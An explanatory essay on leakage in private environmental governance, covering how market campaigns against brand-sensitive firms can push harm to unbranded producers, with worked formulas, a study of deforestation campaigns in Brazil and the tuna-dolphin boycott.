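# Leakage beyond brand-sensitive firms in private environmental governance

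## How market campaigns work and what leakage means

In private environmental governance, companies and campaign groups set and enforce environmental rules through purchasing policies, pacts or certification rather than law. For example, a retailer may sell only certified fish, or traders may agree among themselves not to buy soy from recently cleared rainforest. Many such rules start with a market campaign, which puts public pressure on a company, through its customers, investors or reputation, to change its own conduct or that of its suppliers.

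Pressure from market campaigns works best on brand-sensitive firms, which stand to lose sales, investors or staff if the public links them to harm. But these firms buy only part of the world's beef, timber or palm oil. Much of the rest passes through unbranded producers, whose names the final customer does not know and whom a campaign can hardly hurt. Harm may continue among these producers, and it may also move to them because of the campaign. This movement is called leakage. Whether a campaign did any good beyond the companies it named depends on how much leakage occurs. The same question applies to public pressure on the best-known AI companies, which have rivals abroad and rivals that publish their models for anyone to run.

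### How a campaign turns into a rule

A campaign group begins by documenting a harm, for instance by matching satellite images of a forest clearing to the plantation responsible. It follows the goods along the supply chain until it reaches a company the public knows, and publishes the connection. That company seldom owns the plantation, so it exerts influence mainly through its purchasing. It writes a condition into its contracts (no palm oil from land cleared after a certain date, say), asks suppliers for proof, and drops those who cannot provide it. Suppliers who want to keep the customer then set the same condition for the farms they buy from.

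The legal scholar Vandenbergh (2013), in *Private Environmental Governance*, defines private governance as any action by non-governmental bodies that pursues ends people usually expect of governments, such as protecting a fishery or cutting pollution. His definition covers both certification schemes with many members and a single clause in a contract between two firms. It applies whatever the motive, so a company that acts only to protect its reputation still qualifies. Shaming, boycotts, private inspections and cancelled contracts replace the inspectors and fines that would enforce a statute.

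Vandenbergh explains why companies and campaigners take on this work by starting with the problem of a shared resource. Each fishing boat keeps its whole catch but bears only a small part of the loss from a shrinking stock, so every boat overfishes. The classic answer is an authority that can compel restraint, which in practice means a government. Where the resource crosses borders, many governments have to agree, and often they do not. Even a single government can stall. When Vandenbergh wrote, the United States Congress had passed no major environmental statute since 1990. In *The Why and Whether of Private Environmental Governance*, Vandenbergh, Light and Salzman use farm runoff as their teaching case. Runoff is the leading cause of poor water quality in the United States, Congress has been unwilling to impose standards on farmers, and fifty years of agency effort have had limited success.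 An advocate who has given up on Congress can still go to the food companies that buy from those farms.

The Forest Stewardship Council, the leading timber certification body, was founded in 1994 after governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty around the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. Environmental and human rights groups wrote their own standards instead and persuaded wood companies and traders to join them. By 2013, Vandenbergh reports, private certification covered about 14 percent of the world's temperate forests and 7 percent of the fish caught for people to eat. These figures measure coverage, the share of production, trade or land subject to a commitment. The remaining 86 percent of forests and 93 percent of fish matter more for leakage.

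Coverage is also a poor measure of what a scheme has changed, since the certified forest may already have been well managed. A better measure is additionality, the reduction in harm beyond what would have happened without the commitment. Garrett and Carlson (2016) looked for additionality in the two roundtable schemes that certify soy and palm oil. They found that the schemes' standards were much stricter than national policy in every producing country except Brazil and Uruguay. This suggests the schemes could reduce harm, but a strict standard adds nothing if the farms that sign up already met it.

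### Four things that share one name

"Leakage" can refer to at least four different things. People who doubt a campaign often point to the harm that continues after it and call all of it leakage.

Some of the harm was never within the campaign's reach. A rancher who cleared forest to supply local butchers before the campaign, and does the same afterwards, is not selling to them because of the campaign. His clearing limits what the campaign can achieve but does not cancel anything it has achieved.

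Reshuffling happens when committed buyers take the clean goods and everyone else takes the rest, while production stays the same. The committed company's claim about its own purchases may be true even though the change in who buys what has no effect on the forest.

Newly displaced harm is damage that would not have happened in that place, or been done by that firm, without the campaign. This is leakage in the proper sense, and the only one of the four that reduces a real gain.

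Laundering means passing non-compliant goods through a compliant seller to hide their origin, as when a farmer who has recently cleared land sells through a neighbour whose papers are in order. Aidenvironment's *Spot market allows deforestation linked palm oil to enter NDPE supply chains* (2024) describes a similar practice. Palm oil groups use related entities, which the industry calls shadow companies, to distance themselves from the subsidiaries that clear forest. This lets the groups keep selling to buyers with an NDPE policy ("no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation", the usual pledge in palm oil). The buyer's records are wrong in this case, but the harm has not moved. Better tracing can catch laundering, but it does not help against reshuffling, where every certificate is genuine.

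Bastos Lima, Persson and Meyfroidt (2019), in *Leakage and boosting effects in environmental governance*, give the strict definition. An effect counts as leakage only if the intervention caused it and it worsens the same thing the intervention set out to change. The causal condition excludes the rancher who sells to local butchers. Much of the argument is about the other condition, that the effect must concern the intervention's target. In 2006 the big soy traders in Brazil signed the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a pledge not to buy soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon. If the pledge pushed some soy into the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east, that would be leakage if the target was native vegetation, but not if it was only rainforest. Bastos Lima and colleagues think the framing shifted over the years as more people came to value the savanna, so critics now fault the pact for missing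 a target its founders never set.

Leakage may be deliberate. Vietnam restricted logging in its natural forests in the 1990s while it built up an export industry in wood products. Even its own optimistic estimates of plantation timber left a shortfall that only imports from neighbouring countries could fill. There is no direct proof of intent, but its planners could hardly have overlooked the shortfall. A company that sells off a supplier with a poor environmental record may also foresee the leakage.

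Harm can be displaced to other firms, other places or other buyers. It moves to other firms when a committed trader drops a plantation and an uncommitted trader helps it expand. It moves to other places when agricultural corporations respond to a stricter rule in one jurisdiction by investing in another. It can also move to other buyers. Among the palm oil companies that Aidenvironment followed, some that were clearing forest sold mostly to markets where demands for sustainability are weak. However, a change of buyer is only reshuffling unless the new buyers' demand causes clearing that would not otherwise have happened.

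### The arithmetic, with an invented example

Two short formulas keep the accounts straight:

leakage rate = displaced harm / avoided harm

net benefit = avoided harm × (1 − leakage rate)

*Local Solutions to Global Problems* (Bushnell, Peterman and Wolfram, 2008) cites a forecast of leakage from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon trading scheme among ten northeastern and mid-Atlantic American states. The modelling, done before the scheme began, projected that for every 100 tons of carbon dioxide cut at power plants inside the scheme, 18 to 27 tons would move to states outside it. That would mean a leakage rate of 0.18 to 0.27 and a net benefit of 73 to 82 tons.

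Reshuffling is harder to see in the records. In an invented example, a region grows 100 tonnes of a crop, 30 on newly cleared land and 70 on old farmland. Some buyers, who together need 60 tonnes, then commit to buying only crops from old farmland. Traders can supply them without any grower changing anything. They send 60 of the 70 tonnes from old farmland to the committed buyers and sell the other 10, along with the 30 from cleared land, to buyers who did not commit.

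The committed buyers may nonetheless report a success. If they used to buy at random, 18 of their 60 tonnes came from cleared land, and now none do. Over the same period, the other buyers' purchases from cleared land rose from 12 tonnes to 30. No harm on the ground was avoided or displaced. Anyone who mistakenly counts the 18 tonnes as avoided harm must also count 18 tonnes as displaced harm, which makes the leakage rate 100 percent and the net benefit zero.

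Suppose instead that the committed buyers want 80 tonnes. Clean supply falls 10 tonnes short, so they bid up its price. Only 20 tonnes of demand remain for the 30 tonnes from cleared land, so the price of that crop falls. The gap between the two prices gives growers a reason to stop clearing, but also a reason to launder, which becomes more profitable as the gap widens. Suppose growers respond by producing 10 tonnes on old pasture instead of fresh clearings. The displaced cattle push into forest elsewhere, where ranchers clear as much land as 3 tonnes of crop would have needed. The leakage rate is 0.3, and the net benefit is the avoided clearing for 7 tonnes of crop. The campaign still reduces clearing despite the leakage, which it doesn't do when committed buyers want only 60 tonnes.

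A commitment starts to change production roughly when committed demand exceeds the clean supply that already exists. Bushnell and colleagues make the same point with sea bass. If California buys 10 percent of the world's catch and bans fish caught by unsustainable methods, but more than 10 percent of the catch is already sustainable, sellers can divert those fish to California and no one has to fish differently. They compare this to a consumer boycott, which fails when enough other shoppers are indifferent to the cause and happy to buy from the boycotted firm. Their result assumes that rerouting the goods costs nothing and that outside buyers don't mind which kind they get. Where shipping is expensive or other customers have begun to care, a smaller commitment might be enough to change production.

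Their account of American electricity includes cases on both sides of the threshold. California required its utilities to direct new baseload purchases and investments to low-carbon plants. Plenty of plants outside the state already qualified, so the utilities could buy from those and leave the dirty ones to serve other states. State quotas for renewable power, by contrast, required new capacity. Many called for 15 percent or more, but only California and Maine then generated more than 10 percent of their power from renewables, and 27 states were seeking the same supply at once.

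The supply of certified crops seems to exceed demand from committed buyers fairly often. Eco-Business' *Blinding consumers to the true cost of soy?* describes a soy market in which certification steers buyers towards farmers who can meet the standard at little or no cost, because the premium is too small to persuade other farmers to change. Palm oil suppliers told Aidenvironment that they have trouble selling their certified oil. Excess supply could explain this, but the cost of keeping certified oil separate may also deter buyers.

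### How prices carry harm elsewhere

In *It's time to fix the biodiversity leak*, Balmford, Ball and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In activity-shifting leakage, people subject to a rule move their farming or logging to another site. Market leakage can move harm without anyone deciding to move it, because a change in price leads other producers to produce more. These producers may live in another country and never have heard of the campaign.

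Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, work out the market version for a forest closed to logging. Mills that used its timber turn to other forests, and the price goes up. At the higher price, owners elsewhere cut more trees and some customers use less wood. The extra cutting is the leak, and the wood that customers forgo is the real saving. The formula is

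L = 100 × e × C_N / ([e − E × (1 + φ)] × C_R)

where L is leakage in percent. The supply elasticity e is the percentage by which owners raise output when the price rises by one percent, and E, a negative number, is the matching figure for demand. The size of the closure, φ, is the timber the closed forest used to supply divided by the timber from everywhere else. C_N is the carbon lost per unit of wood cut outside, and C_R the carbon saved per unit left standing inside. With e at 1, E at −1, φ at 0.1 and equal carbon in both forests, leakage comes to about 47 percent.

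Leakage is higher when producers respond readily to price and when customers have few substitutes. The percentage that leaks is also higher when the closure is small. In the same example, a very small reserve leaks about 50 percent, while one that had supplied as much as all other forests combined leaks 33 percent, so a project can't avoid leakage by being small. A project's surroundings may matter too. The Nature Conservancy's *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought* describes a recent model that suggests leakage is higher for new projects in landscapes that already have many. The two findings appear to conflict, but they may both be right, because the older formula compares two settled states of a market and the newer model follows forests through time.

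Leakage can exceed 100 percent if the ratio of C_N to C_R is high enough. The price terms in the formula cannot push it that high on their own, because the extra cutting never exceeds the cutting it replaces. With the numbers above, leakage passes 100 percent, and net benefit turns negative, once each unit of wood cut outside releases more than 2.1 times the carbon saved inside. Balmford and colleagues give a plausible case involving wildlife instead of carbon, in which 1,000 square kilometres of British arable land return to nature and imports replace all the lost wheat, barley and oilseed rape. The imports come largely from countries richer in species, so the damage abroad well exceeds the gain at home. Restoring Brazilian soy land would probably produce a net gain, because most of the replacement soy would grow in places with fewer species to lose.

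Market campaigns act on purchases more than on production, so they can also cause leakage through prices. When big buyers turn away from a dirty product, its price falls, which leads buyers elsewhere to use more of it. Economists call this demand-side leakage. Bushnell and colleagues note that it trades off against reshuffling. A campaign can cause demand-side leakage only if it actually reduces demand for the dirty product, because if sellers find new buyers for every dirty tonne at the old price, the price doesn't fall and there is no extra consumption.

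Estimates of market leakage vary so widely that no standard rate can be carried over from one product to another. American restrictions on logging old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest cut the harvest there by about 2.1 billion board-feet a year and, according to an estimate cited by Balmford and colleagues, raised it elsewhere in North America by 1.7 billion, or 81 percent of the reduction. Filewod and McCarney (2023), in *Avoiding leakage from nature-based offsets by design*, find that models of halted logging in rich countries typically give leakage of at least 70 to 80 percent. For soy, however, a simulation described by Kansas State University found insignificant international leakage because production moved to existing American farmland.

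Leakage estimates are uncertain even for a single project. When Filewod and McCarney applied a version of the formula to a forest project in British Columbia, they got about 69 percent, and changing the elasticities by a quarter gave results from 58 to 78 percent. The project had been deducting about 11 percent for leakage from the carbon credits it sold. Many studies also use displaced timber as a proxy for displaced carbon, and *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry* (2025) finds it a poor one. In that model, some project designs have negative leakage, meaning that forests outside the project gain carbon.

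### When outsiders improve as well

Bastos Lima and colleagues call a helpful spillover of this kind a boosting effect. It meets the first two conditions for leakage, cause and target, but the change is beneficial. They distinguish five channels. Most studies of leakage cover the two economic ones, the movement of activity and changes in prices. The other three are information, motivation and institutions, and each can have helpful or harmful effects.

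Information mostly helps. Organic dairy farming spread from farm to farm as neighbours saw its costs and earnings. When the Brazilian government blacklisted municipalities for heavy deforestation, clearing also fell in adjacent municipalities, presumably because people there learned from what happened to their neighbours. Effects on motivation are less predictable. Payments for conservation can strengthen a farmer's own wish to protect forest, but farmers in Mexico and Nicaragua who had grown used to such payments threatened to clear forest if the money stopped. Effects on institutions can also be helpful or harmful. Some governments have incorporated private standards into their own rules. Indonesia and Malaysia responded to the main private palm oil standard by creating public ones, which Bastos Lima and colleagues offer as a possible case of weaker rivals undermining the original.

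A large enough group of committed buyers can also move a whole industry to a stricter standard, because making everything to that standard becomes cheaper than running two production lines or keeping two sets of books. Bushnell and colleagues point to California's rules on vehicle pollution, which often later became national rules. A campaign against a few famous firms might have the same effect if those firms buy enough. The sea bass and car examples differ mainly in the share of buyers who are committed and the cost of serving two markets.

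### Measuring the effect against a comparison group

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a campaign, so researchers estimate it. They usually use a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures harm before and after a commitment starts, both in places or firms under the commitment and in similar ones outside it. They treat the change in the outside group as what would have happened anyway, assuming that crop prices, weather and politics affected both groups alike. The estimated effect is the change in the group under the commitment minus the change in the outside group.

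Leakage violates this assumption. Suppose, in another invented example, that two districts each clear 100 hectares a year and that falling crop prices alone would have cut this to 80 in each. A commitment covers one district and reduces clearing there to 70, but the other 10 hectares move to the second district, which clears 90. Comparing the falls of 30 and 10 hectares suggests that the policy saved 20. In fact it saved nothing overall, because the two districts together cleared 160 hectares, the same as they would have without it. The estimate is also twice the policy's local effect of 10 hectares, because the displaced clearing raised the total in the comparison district. With boosting, neighbouring districts improve because of the policy, so the gap narrows and the policy looks less effective than it is.

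Researchers can choose a comparison group that the displaced harm is unlikely to reach, or study the neighbouring area separately to see whether clearing rose there. Both approaches can work when ranchers move nearby, but they help little with market leakage, because a world price affects every district that grows the crop. Filewod and McCarney conclude that the alternatives also have faults. Trade accounts can show a suspicious pattern without showing its cause, and economic models depend on elasticities that nobody knows very well. A finding of less clearing under a commitment than outside it is therefore only partial evidence unless researchers also show where the crop went.

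## Which firms campaigns target and where their effect stops

Campaign groups lack the resources to press every firm in an industry, so they have to choose targets. Economists have modelled this choice, and some of the models also predict what the firms left untargeted will do. Evidence on those firms is much scarcer, and the best of it comes from a recent study of soy and beef in Brazil.

### Why activists pick well-known firms

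The economist David Baron calls these contests private politics, which he defines as conflicts that people settle without relying on legislation or the courts (Baron 2003, *Private Politics*). In the model in Baron (2001), *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, an activist wants a firm to change its production methods for the benefit of people the activist supports. The firm is not under the authority of the activist, whose influence comes from the possibility of public support.

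A good target is therefore a firm that the public can punish. Baron (2003), writing for managers in *Going Head to Head*, advises activists to look for companies that sell consumer goods, operate in several countries, and have customers who can switch cheaply to a rival. Shell met these conditions in 1995, when Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell UK planned to sink at sea. German drivers could fill up elsewhere at almost no extra cost. Sales at Shell's German stations fell 20 to 30 percent that June, and Shell UK gave up the plan. A maker of machine tools is harder for the public to punish because it sells to other businesses.

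Many of the firms that do the most harm are more like the toolmaker than like Shell. Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, describes how activists went after a firm's suppliers and distributors when the firm itself was too costly to target or had little to lose. Hatte and Koenig (2017), in *The Geography of NGO Activism against Multinational Corporations*, credit Baron and Diermeier (2007) with distinguishing direct campaigns, which target the firm that did the damage, from indirect ones, which target another firm in the same supply chain. In 2013, for example, the Rainforest Action Network pressed Heinz to stop buying palm oil from its Indonesian suppliers, although the network's real concern was how growers produced the oil. A former head of Greenpeace Belgium told an academic seminar that the group targets the well-known customer of an unknown supplier to change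 the supplier.

In *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, Abito, Diermeier and Besanko (2019) model activists choosing between two possible targets. If the two firms are in different industries, activists are likely to focus on the one with the weaker reputation or the one that cares more about its reputation. The firm that cares more is often a consumer-facing company rather than one of the suppliers causing the harm.

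It is less clear whether good conduct protects a firm. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) presents a model in which confrontational activists end up campaigning against firms that only maximise profit, while cooperative activists work with responsible firms. But the oil company BP had promoted solar power and promised to cut its emissions. When it sought to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge, a Greenpeace campaigner said this green image had given the organisation the impetus to hold BP to its implicit promises. In 2002, BP left the group that was lobbying for drilling there.

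### What the theories predict for everyone else

Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, but he still thinks they matter. He compares them to the American president's veto. Congress rewrites bills to avoid a veto, so the small number of vetoes is a poor measure of the president's power. Firms may likewise change their policies before anyone targets them. If so, a campaign also improves conduct at firms it never names, which is a boosting effect. However, this should only work on firms that could plausibly be targeted next, so a trader whose customers don't care about forests has no reason to act early.

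The theory of indirect campaigns implies that an unbranded supplier has to change its practices if it can't replace a targeted customer such as Heinz, and will otherwise sell to somebody else.

Aldashev, Limardi and Verdier (2013), in *Watchdogs of the Invisible Hand*, model a whole industry, in which firms can enter or leave and profit margins depend on competition. They find that the industry may settle into either of two long-run states. One has fewer firms, most of them socially responsible, and the other has more firms, with a smaller share of them responsible. The version published in 2015 uses the model to explain why firms in developing countries leave an industry when activist pressure grows. Leakage then depends on who takes over the orders of a firm that leaves. In the first state they probably go to a responsible firm, but in the second they may well not. An outsider can't tell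 which state the industry is heading for by counting the firms that gave in to activists.

Oberthür (2026), in *Making a Difference?*, uses a simpler model of a farming firm that can either clear more land or invest in the land it has. The firm clears land until

P × F_L = c + ρ(M)

where P is the price of the crop, F_L the extra output from one more hectare, and c the physical cost of clearing it. M is the amount of monitoring by campaigners, and ρ(M) is the reputational cost that this monitoring adds to each hectare cleared. When a campaign raises ρ, the firm stops clearing sooner and farms its existing land more intensively. For an unbranded producer, ρ would stay near zero, and it would clear as much as before. It would not clear more, but only because the model holds P fixed, which rules out market leakage from the start.

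### Who gets targeted in practice

*Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) was one of the first tests of such theories on a set of real campaigns. It identified the campaigns from newspaper reports, and newspapers probably cover a campaign more when its target is famous. In 2011, Lenox and Eesley argued that large, visible firms attract activists partly because campaigns against them bring publicity and donations. An activist with these motives may choose a target that does little of the harm.

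Hatte and Koenig had broader data from Sigwatch, a consultancy that monitors campaign groups for corporate clients. Between 2010 and 2015 it recorded campaigns by 3,359 groups that named 7,170 firms. The clearest pattern is that groups prefer targets close to home. In the 2020 published version of their paper, Hatte and Koenig estimate that groups are 3.45 times as likely to target a domestic firm as a foreign one. Foreign firms from countries that share the group's language draw 1.63 times as many campaigns as other foreign firms. When a group targets a foreign firm, the dispute is usually about something that happened in the group's own country (75 percent of such cases in the 2017 version). Hatte and Koenig therefore question how well these groups can monitor production in remote, unfamiliar places.

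Some of this pattern may reflect where companies do business. *Local Global Watchdogs* (2021) adds firms' sourcing to the analysis and finds that the number of campaigns depends on the country the goods come from, as well as the home countries of the campaigning group and the firm. It uses a larger Sigwatch dataset, with 102,532 campaigns by VoxEU's count.

The evidence that activists prefer famous brands is weaker. Hatte and Koenig point out that food and drink accounts for 10 percent of the world's brands and 9 percent of campaigns. But this compares sectors, so it can't show whether activists choose the best-known firms within a sector. The testimony from Greenpeace Belgium supports the idea more directly, though it comes from one organisation.

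A campaign against a few firms can still reach a large part of a trade, because supply chains for tropical crops tend to have only a handful of traders between many farmers and many shoppers. Grabs, Cammelli and colleagues report in *Designing effective and equitable zero-deforestation supply chain policies* (2021) that company and industry commitments covered around 60 percent of Brazil's soy exports and 85 percent of its beef exports. In remote frontier areas, a trader may be almost the only buyer, which gives farmers a strong reason to comply.

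Grabs and colleagues also found that uncommitted markets remained for every commodity they studied (palm oil, soy, cattle and cocoa), mostly among domestic buyers and importers in the Global South. They expect that farmers shut out by committed traders will often keep clearing forest, even if they get a lower price or travel further to find a buyer.

### Measuring the effect of campaigns in Brazil

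Oberthür tested whether campaigns against traders change land use. He used Sigwatch records of 169 deforestation campaigns against 36 firms, including the meatpackers JBS, Marfrig and Minerva and the grain traders Cargill and Bunge. He linked these firms to 3,520 Brazilian municipalities through trade records and used satellite maps to track land use in each from 2012 to 2023.

The link is a measure of exposure:

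exposure of a municipality = sum over all firms of (the firm's share of its 2011 exports × 1 if a campaign targeted the firm, 0 if not)

In an invented example, a municipality sent 50 percent of its soy and beef exports through firm A in 2011, 20 percent through firm B and 30 percent through firm C. Campaigns then target A and B, so the municipality's exposure is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A neighbouring municipality that exported only through C has an exposure of zero. The shares stay at their 2011 values because a campaign might change which firms buy from which municipalities.

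The measure covers only exports. Once A becomes a target, a municipality that exports its whole herd through A has an exposure of 1. So does one that sells nearly all its cattle to Brazilian butchers and exports the rest through A. Exposure therefore does not show how easily local ranchers could switch to other buyers.

The comparison works only if campaigns don't start in response to forest trends in particular municipalities. Oberthür argues that they don't. Investigations take months or years, and groups often time their reports for events such as climate conferences and shareholder meetings. A typical firm also buys from about 700 municipalities, so clearing in any one of them is unlikely to affect when a campaign starts.

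He then compares changes in forest cover, including savanna, with exposure in the previous two-year period. He controls for lasting differences between municipalities, nationwide changes over time, environmental fines and existing zero-deforestation commitments, among other things. At full exposure, a municipality kept 0.515 percentage points more of its area under forest over two years than it would have with no exposure. This effect is large, since the average municipality lost 0.244 points over two years, but full exposure is rare. In the invented municipality, with an exposure of 0.7, the predicted gain is 0.36 points, or 36 km² if it covers 10,000 km². Among municipalities with any exposure, the average was 0.34, which implies a gain of about 0.18 points.

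The predicted gains add up to about 32,275 km² of avoided loss between 2014 and 2023, roughly the area of Belgium. That is 19 percent of the loss that occurred, or about 16 percent of what would have occurred without the campaigns. For comparison, Oberthür cites an estimate that federal policies avoided about 73,000 km² of clearing between 2005 and 2009.

Most of the gain came from ranchers turning less forest into pasture. Full exposure to cattle campaigns reduced this conversion by 0.420 points and full exposure to soy campaigns by 0.589. Soy campaigns can affect ranching because frontier land often goes from forest to pasture and later to soy. Because of the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a rancher who clears Amazon forest can't count on selling soy from that land later.

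Cattle campaigns also raised direct conversion of forest to soy by 0.025 points, equal to about 6 percent of the pasture clearing they avoided. This is a small leak from one product to another within the same municipalities.

If farmers offset the lost expansion by producing more on existing farmland, prices need not rise, and others have less reason to clear forest. The evidence that they do this is mixed. Full exposure to cattle campaigns raised cattle output per hectare by 3.6 percent, but the estimate is only weakly significant. Soy yields fell at first, perhaps because farmers were planting on worn-out pasture, and recovered over the next few periods.

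### How secure the estimate is

Oberthür ran two placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. The first shifted the dates of the campaigns. Exposure in the preceding period had a clear effect, while exposure to campaigns that had not yet happened had none, so the exposed municipalities had not been losing less forest before the campaigns. The second replaced the deforestation campaigns with unrelated ones against the same firms, such as Oxfam America's 2017 campaign over safety at JBS's American plants. These had no detectable effect on forests, which suggests that bad publicity in general does not explain the result.

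A separate difference-in-differences comparison gave similar numbers. Here a municipality counts as treated from the year a campaign first targets a firm that handled more than half of the municipality's 2011 exports. The gain was 0.27 points in the first year after treatment began, 0.38 in the second and a peak of 0.43 in the third. It was still positive in the fifth year, probably because groups tend to target the same firms repeatedly.

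The main weakness is that the variation in exposure comes from campaigns against only 36 companies, even though the data cover thousands of municipalities. To see how much this matters, Oberthür randomly reassigned the campaign histories among the firms 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. In 6.2 percent of these runs, the effect was at least as large, in either direction, as the original estimate (p = 0.062), which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold. He reasonably attributes this to the test's limited power with so few firms.

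A bigger problem appears when Oberthür leaves out one firm at a time. The estimate falls from 0.515 to 0.146 without Minerva and to 0.169 without Marfrig, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that no single firm drives the result. The study is better evidence that campaigns against a few large exporters reduced clearing than that deforestation campaigns usually reduce it.

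### Where the effect stops

The effect differs greatly between Brazil's main natural regions. The table gives the change in forest and savanna at full exposure, in percentage points of municipal area over two years, with standard errors in brackets.

| Region | Cattle campaigns | Soy campaigns | Average change in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.87 (0.31) | 1.43 (0.33) | −0.96 |
| Cerrado | 0.35 (0.22) | −0.30 (0.23) | −0.49 |
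| Atlantic forest | 0.21 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.06) | −0.02 |

The large effects in the Amazon are unsurprising because most campaigns are about the Amazon and the main industry agreements apply there. Oberthür concludes that campaigns work by reinforcing commitments firms have already made. That would explain why he finds no detectable effect in the Cerrado, where soy is now expanding fastest and the Moratorium does not apply. But campaigners also paid the Cerrado less attention, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

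The Cerrado result does not rule out an effect. Campaigns may have protected a good deal of the savanna or made things worse there. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.15 points to an extra loss of 0.75 for soy campaigns, and from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.79 for cattle campaigns.

The theory of target choice also suggests that the effect should depend on where the goods end up. Oberthür estimates a gain of 1.07 points for trade links to the European Union and the United States and 0.51 for links to other markets. The gap is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. If the two estimates are independent, the gap is about 1.75 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

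The 0.51 is perhaps more informative than the gap, because it is clearly above zero. Targeted traders seem to have changed some of their buying for less demanding markets too. If they had only reshuffled their sales, sending clean beef to Europe and the rest elsewhere, links to those markets should show little or no gain. Pressure on a trader may therefore protect forest even where the final buyers are indifferent, at least if the trader also supplies more demanding buyers.

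### Displacement that the study could miss

If campaigns pushed clearing from more exposed municipalities into less exposed ones, Oberthür's comparison would overstate their effect. The placebo tests can't detect this, because displaced clearing, like a real reduction, would follow deforestation campaigns with the same delay and would not follow unrelated ones. The most and least exposed quarters of municipalities lost forest at similar rates until 2015, but by 2023 the least exposed quarter had lost roughly twice as large a share of its forest cover. Both successful campaigns and displacement could produce that pattern.

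A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes that half the land is fully exposed, the other half is not exposed at all, and 20 percent of the avoided clearing moves from the first half to the second. For every 100 km² saved in the exposed half, the other half then loses an extra 20 km². Comparing the halves gives a saving of 120 km², but the net saving is only 80 km². The 32,275 km² would then shrink to about 21,500 km². The 20 percent is invented, and the study does not estimate the real figure.

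The error could also run the other way, if Baron is right that firms clean up to avoid becoming the next target.

The Cerrado estimate is imprecise, and even a precise one would do little to settle whether Amazon campaigns displaced clearing into the region. Oberthür estimates the effect for each region by comparing municipalities within it. If the campaigns drove soy or cattle into the Cerrado and the extra clearing spread evenly across it, clearing would rise by the same amount in exposed and unexposed municipalities, and the comparison would not detect the increase.

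Oberthür finds signs of relocation to the Atlantic forest region in eastern Brazil, where farmers cleared most of the land long ago. At full exposure, pasture there grew by 0.61 points after cattle campaigns and 0.48 after soy campaigns. He interprets this as firms under pressure over the Amazon buying more from a region with little forest left to clear. Exposed municipalities there kept slightly more forest, so he concludes that the relocation did not offset the gains in the Amazon.

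That seems right for the forest inside those municipalities. But the area under soy also grew there after cattle campaigns. If forest, pasture and soy all took up more land, something else must have taken up less, presumably other crops. The study doesn't track where farmers grew those crops instead, and some of that land may have been forest.

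## Tuna caught with dolphins in the eastern Pacific

Oberthür had to infer the effect of campaigns in Brazil from satellite maps and export records. In the eastern Pacific tuna fishery, observers on the boats count the dead dolphins, and the three largest American buyers all changed their policy on the same day in 1990. This makes it easier to track changes in dolphin deaths, but not to determine who was responsible for them.

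### Why boats set nets around dolphins

Off the Pacific coast of tropical America, large yellowfin tuna travel with schools of spotted and spinner dolphins. Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues (2021) explain in *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* that water with very little oxygen not far below the surface keeps the tuna in a shallow, warm layer. Traveling together may protect the dolphins, the tuna or both from predators. It also makes the tuna easier to find, because crews can spot dolphins and the seabirds above them from a long distance. Tuna of this size sell for more than smaller ones.

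Crews used to catch these fish one at a time with poles and hooks. Synthetic netting and hydraulic hauling gear then made purse seines practical. These nets are up to two kilometres long and close at the bottom. In a "dolphin set", speedboats chase the dolphins and herd them together while the main vessel lays its net around them. The tuna stay with the dolphins, so the net captures both. The crew wants only the tuna, but some dolphins tangle in the mesh and drown. Estimated dolphin deaths peaked at 550,000 in 1961.

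Fishermen looked early for ways to release dolphins from their nets, partly because freeing them took time. In 1959 a San Diego captain tried reversing his boat with the net half hauled in, which pulls the far edge under water and spills the dolphins out while the tuna stay deeper. In 1971 two captains named Medina added a panel of finer mesh at that end, where the dolphins' flippers and snouts tended to catch. By 1975, reversing freed about 95 percent of the captured dolphins. Dolphin deaths fell to about 20,000 a year by 1980, then rose to about 133,000 in 1986.

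### The boycott

In 1987 an undercover activist on a Panamanian boat filmed dolphins dying in the net, and American national television showed the film. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *United States consumers boycott tuna to protect dolphins, 1988-1990* describes petitions on university campuses and private lobbying of the chief executive of Heinz, which owned the StarKist brand. Heinz was the kind of target that Baron recommends, a consumer company whose customers could easily switch to another brand.

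Heinz gave in on 12 April 1990. It pledged that StarKist would sell only "dolphin-safe" tuna within three months, and Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea made similar pledges within hours, according to Danaher and Mark's *Flipper vs WTO*. Deseret News' *Tuna canners net praise with dolphin policy* reported that StarKist had 35 percent of the American market and that the president of Heinz expected the change to add at least a couple of cents to the price of a can. Americans were still eating more tuna each year, but Reason's *Sorry, Charley* (1990) reported that the canners worried the boycott was slowing their growth.

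### Where the boats and the tuna went

Many American boats had left the fishery before the boycott. The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 required the fleet to bring dolphin deaths close to zero, and stricter rules followed in 1981. Ballance and colleagues report that many owners registered their boats in other countries, or fished in other regions by other methods, partly because of these rules. The American share of the fleet that made dolphin sets fell from 75 percent in the mid-1970s to 42 percent in 1984. Boats from other countries replaced the American ones, and the total number of boats kept rising.

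This looks like leakage to other firms, one of the three outlets for displaced activity, but it was caused by a law rather than a market campaign. It may explain part of the rise in deaths up to 1986, though nobody has worked out how much, and the timing is disputed. According to the American fisheries service's page *Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP)*, only a few American boats remained in the fishery by the early 1980s. That is hard to reconcile with the 42 percent figure, or with the 101 tuna boats that Schoell (1999) counts in San Diego in 1980. Schoell also doubts that the 1972 law was the main cause of the fleet's decline.

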